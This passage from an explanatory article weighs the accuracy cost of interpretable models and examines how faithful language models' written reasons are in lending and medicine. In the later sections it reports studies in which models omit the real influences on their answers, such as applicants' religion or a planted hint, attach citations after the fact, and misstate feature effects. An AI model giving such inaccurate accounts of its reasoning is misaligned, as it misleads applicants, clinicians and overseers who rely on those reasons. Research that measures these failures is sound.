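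For classification, the EBM is slightly behind boosted trees but well behind the pretrained models. If an EBM had an AUC of 0.900 on some task, these averages would correspond to about 0.903 for LightGBM and 0.919 for LimiX-2. The conversion is approximate because it uses averages and because some tasks use a different error measure. For numerical outcomes, the EBM is further behind boosted trees but far ahead of the linear model.

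The claim that interpretable models lose almost no accuracy on tabular data was easier to defend when boosted trees were the best alternative. In the first leaderboard, from June 2025, the gap to the best error was 14.4 per cent for the EBM and 8.3 per cent for LightGBM. Both gaps have since grown, mainly because newer pretrained models have lowered the best error. Pretrained models still led in November 2026, according to *Seldon TFM family* (2026).

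It may be possible to combine the two approaches. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a pretrained model that generates the curves of an additive model. A person could then read the curves without understanding the network that produced them.

These averages do not show whether interpretable models lose more accuracy in medicine or in lending. TabArena also splits each dataset at random and leaves out data that change over time, whereas a bank uses its model on next year's applicants and a hospital may buy a model developed elsewhere. Under such conditions, an additive model might lose less accuracy than a black box.

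*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an additive model that has a term for every pair of features. On the 300 datasets of another benchmark, TALENT, the model ranked 11th of 29 methods at predicting numbers and 7th of 32 at classification. The researchers then removed a region from each of a group of datasets, trained on the rest and tested on the missing region. On 22 of these datasets, they compared the additive model with LightGBM using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average outcome. R² fell for both models, but by 0.25 less on average for the additive one.

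This evidence is encouraging but limited. Two datasets account for more than 60 per cent of the total difference. The median difference was only 0.12, and the additive model's R² fell further than LightGBM's on four datasets. The experiment also kept the relationship between features and outcome the same, so it did not test spurious features such as hospital markers on X-rays. With 20 features, the additive model would have 190 pair terms, too many for most people to read.

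### Images and text

Additive models suit tables because each column has a meaning. In an X-ray, every part of the lungs moves to different pixels if the patient stands slightly further to the left, so individual pixels have no fixed meaning and a separate curve for each one would be useless.

Some other interpretable image networks compare parts of an image with typical parts of training images, and others predict named concepts and base the decision on those. *Interpretable Machine Learning* argues that such designs can match the accuracy of black boxes on the most challenging vision benchmarks. But a person can follow only the last step of the calculation, because the layers that compare patches or detect concepts are still too complex to read. Whether interpretability reduces accuracy here depends partly on how much of the network has to be readable.

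Requiring the whole model to be readable can greatly reduce its accuracy. In the study of knee pain, a simple model using only the radiologists' standard grade would have missed more than a third of what the neural network could predict.

Text raises a similar problem. The phrases "signs of pneumonia but no fluid" and "signs of fluid but no pneumonia" contain the same words, so a model that adds up a score for each word cannot distinguish them. Scoring pairs of neighbouring words would solve this example, but the number of possible pairs is enormous, and the meaning of a medical note can depend on words that are far apart. TabArena includes only data that naturally come as tables, so its results cannot be extended to images or text.

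### When a small loss is worth accepting

A slightly less accurate interpretable model may still lead to better decisions if people can use its explanations to correct its errors. Suppose 500 patients have a disease. A black-box model finds 92 per cent of them, or 460, and an interpretable model finds 90 per cent, or 450. Both have the same specificity, meaning they correctly clear the same share of healthy patients.

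The black box misses 40 patients and the interpretable model misses 50. Both approaches find 460 patients if the interpretable model's explanations let clinicians catch 10 of those 50 patients (20 per cent) and nobody catches any of the black box's misses.

Clinicians would probably catch some of the black box's misses too, for example because a patient looked ill. If they catch a share a of the interpretable model's misses and a share b of the black box's, the two approaches break even when

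450 + 50a = 460 + 40b, or a = 0.2 + 0.8b

If clinicians caught 10 per cent of the black box's misses, they would have to catch 28 per cent of the interpretable model's misses, or 14 patients, to find as many patients with it as with the black box. The explanations could also persuade them to dismiss some correct results. If they wrongly dismissed 9 of the 450 patients the interpretable model had found, and again caught none of the black box's misses, they would need to catch 19 of the interpretable model's misses instead of 10.

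Clinicians may find it difficult to catch even 10 misses because they don't know which results are wrong. Suppose the hospital also tests 9,500 healthy patients and the specificity is 90 per cent. The interpretable model clears 8,550 of them, along with the 50 patients whose disease it missed. Only 1 in 172 of the patients it clears has the disease, and clinicians are unlikely to study the explanation for each one. If they become more suspicious and send more patients for further tests, some of those patients will be healthy, and the two approaches will no longer have equal specificity.

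It may be more realistic to make up the difference by correcting the model before anyone uses it. If 10 of the 50 misses came from one faulty curve, like the one for asthma, a developer who noticed and repaired it could prevent all 10 without relying on busy clinicians.

The hospital should also check that the gap is real. If researchers had measured the two detection rates in separate groups of 500 diseased patients, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.8 percentage points, so a two-point gap could easily be due to chance.

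### What the public prefers

If a more accurate model is harder to explain, someone has to decide whether accuracy or explainability matters more. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, put this choice to two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each jury had 18 members, chosen to resemble the population of England. They heard from expert witnesses and discussed the question for five days.

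The jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and assessing whether offenders might reoffend. For each use, they chose between three imaginary systems. The table shows how many of the 36 jurors voted for each one.

| Use | Less accurate than experts, full explanation | As accurate as experts, partial explanation | More accurate than experts, no explanation |
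|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the two healthcare scenarios, jurors thought mainly about saving lives and not wasting kidneys. One group compared a transplant to a lottery prize, saying "you just need to know that you won". In recruitment, jurors cared less about accuracy because they doubted that any job had a single best candidate, and they wanted rejected applicants to learn how to improve. In criminal justice, they thought an explanation could help with rehabilitation and make biased decisions easier to challenge. The two juries voted similarly except on recruitment, where Manchester split evenly among the three systems and 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose the middle one.

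The votes conflict with a common assumption about medicine. In *Transparent AI*, Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) imagine a diagnostic tool that is wrong 2 per cent of the time and gives no explanation, and a doctor who is wrong 15 per cent of the time but can explain every decision. They expect most stakeholders to hesitate to trust the tool. The jurors readily accepted a similar trade-off, although doctors might not. van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88 per cent of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, but the physicians were not asked whether they would give up accuracy for it.

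Some of the difference between healthcare and the other fields may be due to the witnesses. In the healthcare scenarios, jurors heard from people close to those affected, including a patient waiting for a kidney, while in the other two they heard from people who might use the systems, such as recruitment staff. Thirty-six people are also too few to estimate public opinion precisely. The ICO, the UK regulator that helped fund the juries, nevertheless drew on the results for its guidance on explanations.

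A later survey, *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, reached the conclusion in its title. In one part of the research, participants used a slider to trade accuracy against explainability for five applications of AI, each in four versions. The instructions told them that more accurate AI is often less explainable. The juries' three systems had the same trade-off, and none combined accuracy with a full explanation. Both studies therefore show what people would choose if they had to give up some accuracy or explainability. They don't show that the public would prefer a black box for a task on which an additive model did equally well.

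## Reasons written by language models in medicine and finance

A large language model can read a medical note or a letter supporting a loan application, which an additive model cannot do. It can also write reasons for its answer in ordinary English, which a patient or a loan applicant could follow without any training.

A language model writes by repeatedly calculating which word or piece of a word is likely to come next and adding one to the text. It produces reasons and answers by this same process, so it can write a fluent reason for almost any answer, including a wrong one. Nothing guarantees that the reason describes the computation behind the answer.

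The inputs also differ, because the loan model has three features whose effects on the score anyone can look up, while a letter has no fixed list of features. The writer's name, tone or spelling might all affect the result. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) describes a hypothetical clinic that decides which patients with chest pain should see a cardiologist the same day. In a simple points score, a raised troponin level (a sign of heart damage) always adds one point. When staff give a chat assistant the same test result, its stated rationale changes, but the change doesn't reliably show how the result affected the decision.

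### Where an explanation can come from

Some models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each new piece of text depends on the text so far, so this reasoning can influence the answer, although other things may also influence it. A justification written after the answer cannot have influenced it, but may still correctly describe what did. A model can also cite sources, which point the reader to evidence for the answer.

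The other two kinds of explanation come from outside the model's own text. One attributes the output to parts of the prompt. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) does this by repeatedly changing words in the prompt and measuring how much each change shifts the output. As in LIME, it then fits a simple linear model near the original prompt to score each word's influence. Like other attributions, these scores can hide the effects of words in combination.

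The last kind analyses the model's internal workings. A researcher could run a language model on two loan applications that differ only in the applicant's religion, copy some of the internal values from one run into the other, and see whether the decision changes. If it did, those values would carry some of religion's influence, regardless of the written reason. This requires access to the model's internals, which banks and hospitals that rent commercial models usually lack. In medicine the approach is almost untried. The review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found no clinical work that tested the causal role of internal representations.

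### Changing the input and checking the reason

Without looking inside a model, researchers can still change one thing in its input, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the stated reason reflects this. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, did so with seven language models acting as loan officers and a set of 2,500 synthetic applications. Software wrote pairs of applications meant to differ in only one characteristic, and the researchers calculated

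effect = approval rate with the characteristic − approval rate without it

They then looked at the pairs in which the decision differed. If no more than 30 per cent of the responses gave the characteristic as a reason, they counted its influence as unstated.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than applicants from the majority religion, but cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair with identical finances, it rejected one applicant, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Five of the seven models favoured women, by 1.5 to 2.8 points, usually without giving sex as a reason. Three favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English, by 2.1 to 4.8 points.

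These effects are small, and some edits may have changed more than the researchers intended. Most decisions were probably unaffected. But a lender could not tell from the model's stated reasons which refusals were affected, so it could not safely copy those reasons into an adverse action notice, which must give the true grounds.

Tests with medical questions have found similar omissions. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. When the researchers added a hint naming a wrong option, the models chose that option 74 to 85 per cent of the time. Claude 4.1 Opus mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, while ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never did. Because the researchers knew the hint had changed the answers, its omission is strong evidence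 that the explanations were unfaithful. A doctor might cause the same problem by typing a suspected diagnosis into the question.

The researchers also hid, one at a time, parts of each question that corresponded to steps in the model's reasoning. Only about 10 per cent of these removals changed the answer. In a similar experiment with six other models and 150 questions, *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) found that removing a clinical concept the model had cited changed the answer 23.3 per cent of the time. The paper concluded that most of the cited concepts had not driven the answers.

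That conclusion is too strong. One question in the study described a newborn with a cleft palate, a small jaw and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini based its answer on a genetic syndrome. Its answer stayed the same when the question omitted the cleft palate and small jaw, but changed when the question omitted the heart defect. The model may have used all three signs, with the heart defect alone being enough to produce the same answer.

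Bolla and colleagues separately reworded the questions while trying to keep every clinical detail, and this often changed the answers too.

| Model | Answer changed after removing a cited concept | Answer changed after rewording only |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 33% | 14% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 10% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 30% |
| MiniMax | 13% | 14% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 51% |

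For the last three models, rewording changed the answer at least as often as removing a cited concept did. The comparison is rough because rewording alters more of the text, but it suggests that some of the changes after a removal had little to do with the concept. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises a related objection to all tests of this type, that even removing a comma can change a language model's output.

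Removing a concept changed the answer more often when the original answer was wrong (39.8 per cent) than when it was right (21.2 per cent). Instability may also help to explain this difference. Bolla and colleagues suspect that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and then rationalise them. But correct answers may also be harder to change because they have more evidence behind them.

### Reasons that help to predict behaviour

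There is a more favourable way to test a written reason, which is to ask whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tried this on 18 language models with 7,000 pairs of similar cases, including patients with possible heart disease or diabetes. Five other models saw the answer to the first case and predicted the answer to the second, with and without the explanation. The measure was

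gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, for example, they would prevent 6 of every 20 errors, a gain of 30 per cent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about its own behaviour that another model's explanations lack.

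However, 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. Written reasons that are informative on average can therefore still be a poor basis for a statement about one person.

A validator can treat a language model's stated reasons as hypotheses and test them by changing the inputs. The validator should also test influences the model never mentions, since these may be the most worrying. Arcuschin and colleagues tested a method for finding such influences by instructing a model to favour or disfavour certain characteristics without saying so. The method found 34 of the 40 biases, but it can test only characteristics that a person or another language model has proposed.

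### Cited sources

Many medical systems first retrieve documents, then have a language model answer from them with citations. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) defines a citation as correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the statement depended on the source. A model that learned the answer in training could attach a supporting document afterwards, and the citation would be correct but not faithful.

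A clinician checking an answer mainly needs a correct citation that is easy to check. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes guidelines to 14 models. The models had to support each claim with an exact quotation, so that a clinician wouldn't have to search a long document.

Most of the models could quote accurately, but their quotations often supported only part of the claim. Claude Opus 5 gave a genuine quotation for 98.0 per cent of its claims but fully supported only 37.1 per cent of them. GPT-5-mini had the highest share of fully supported claims, at 78.3 per cent. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised taking low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the passage it quoted gave only the dose and the purpose, not the week. A hurried reader could easily assume that the quotation confirmed the timing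 as well.

The missing evidence was usually available. The share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1 per cent when the researchers had another model search the guideline sections that Opus 5 had read. The test was fairly easy in one respect, because the researchers generated the questions from the guidelines and so knew the answers were there. Full support doesn't make a claim medically correct, since a guideline can be out of date.

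It is harder to establish whether the model used the source. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) took a few words from a model's answer, added them to a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, and asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named the actor who played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. After they added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon.

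On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, between 9 and 15 per cent of citations moved to the altered passage, compared with 3 per cent on a fourth set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model that developers had trained to search for correct answers were no more faithful. All four models were small, and none of the questions was specifically medical, so the rates may not apply to clinical systems. The added words also made the altered passage seem somewhat relevant. Still, the experiment shows that a model can cite a passage because it contains matching words, not because it provided the evidence for the answer.

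### Putting a scoring model's reasons into words

A lender can avoid relying on a language model's account of its own decision by having a separate scoring model make the decision. Software calculates the feature attributions, and the language model only turns them into sentences, so the prompt has to include them. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) found that when language models had to guess which features mattered in credit models, their rankings generally agreed poorly with the attributions.

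A language model can misreport feature attributions even when it is given them. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) gave five models the SHAP values of the three most influential features for each of 100 applicants in the German credit data whom a scoring model had refused. The table shows how accurately their texts reported each feature's value, whether it had raised or lowered the risk, and its rank in importance.

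| Language model | Values correct | Directions correct | Order correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Mistral Large | 90.0% | 81.0% | 72.3% |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7% | 67.8% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.1% | 60.5% | 74.0% |

In 86 per cent of the errors in direction across this and three other datasets, the explanation gave a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. In the credit model, for instance, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour. This effect is counterintuitive, and GPT-4o-mini never described it correctly. An applicant told that having no account had hurt them might open one and lower their score.

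Errors like these can also affect some groups more than others. In data on employees in Saudi Arabia, GPT-4o-mini usually reversed the effect of having one to five years' experience, which was more common among women. It correctly stated the direction of the most important feature's effect for 37 per cent of women and 70 per cent of men. Hiding the employee's sex would not solve this, because the length of experience triggered the error. The two most accurate models showed no such differences in faithfulness.

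Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, closely examined one faulty explanation of a loan applicant's risk score. The applicant had an income of $92,000 and had asked to borrow $92,000, and the scoring model put the risk of default at 94 per cent. The size of the loan was by far the largest factor. A very small language model wrote an explanation that left out the loan size and attributed the high risk to the applicant's age, income and plan to fund a business venture, all of which had lowered the estimated risk. The text was fluent enough to pass a casual review, though one case doesn't show how often this happens.

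They propose three checks before anyone sees the text:

1. Every feature it names was among those supplied.
2. Every stated direction matches the attribution.
3. The most influential feature appears.

If the text fails the check, the lender can use a fixed template instead. Software has to work out what the text states before checking it, and this step can go wrong. Van den Bulck and colleagues used a language model for this step and found its output fully correct for 94 of 100 texts. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a similar checker that reports each mismatch as feedback on the text.

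A template seems better than a language model for an adverse action notice, which only has to name the factors behind the decision. A language model would add a risk of error to a task that hardly needs one. Good wording also cannot correct attributions based on a badly chosen reference case.

Longer explanations can be easier to understand. In the clinical system described in *NEURON* (2026), texts written by a language model scored 0.81 on criteria meant to reflect human needs, compared with 0.56 for the SHAP values themselves. But *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites research in which the fluency and framing of such explanations led people to keep trusting incorrect outputs.

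### True reasons that give bad advice

A text can pass all three checks and still not help the person who receives it. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) had 20 language models explain refusals made under fixed rules, including US rules on food assistance, student aid and public housing. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, either of which disqualified them. A model named only the assets, so the family could have reduced them, reapplied and been refused again.

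A single complete reason is enough only if it shares a feature with every other reason for the refusal. In the loan model, both rules that lead to refusal include high utilisation, so an explanation that gives either rule in full contains something the applicant could change to reverse the decision. The two housing rules share no feature, so giving only one is not enough.

When a refusal had several possible grounds, the strongest models named enough of them that fixing those named would make approval possible in 92 to 99 per cent of cases. Some small models did this much less often, and most of the models that reasoned before answering fell below 80 per cent when there were four or more independent grounds. Checking whether the stated reasons were true was of little use in finding these failures. Asking the models to list every rule that applied helped, but a lender or benefits office that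 has the decision rules can instead calculate which changes would make approval possible and give the language model that list.

### When checkable evidence is enough

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that for a single isolated decision, being able to verify a model's answer matters more than having a faithful account of how the model reached it. Suppose a language model recommends a drug and quotes a passage from the current guideline. A doctor who reads the passage and confirms that it covers this patient has a good reason to prescribe the drug, even if the model chose the passage after choosing the drug.

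This works only if the doctor has time to check and the source can settle the question. No guideline can confirm that a particular patient has a 30 per cent chance of dying. The model may also quote a source accurately but leave out a warning two paragraphs later. A doctor who wants to know when the model is likely to fail on other patients needs evidence about the model itself.

A refused borrower wants to know why the lender refused, while a doctor wants to know about the patient. Evidence about the patient can answer the doctor's question. A credit record may prove that the borrower paid late, but it can't show that the lender refused the loan for that reason.
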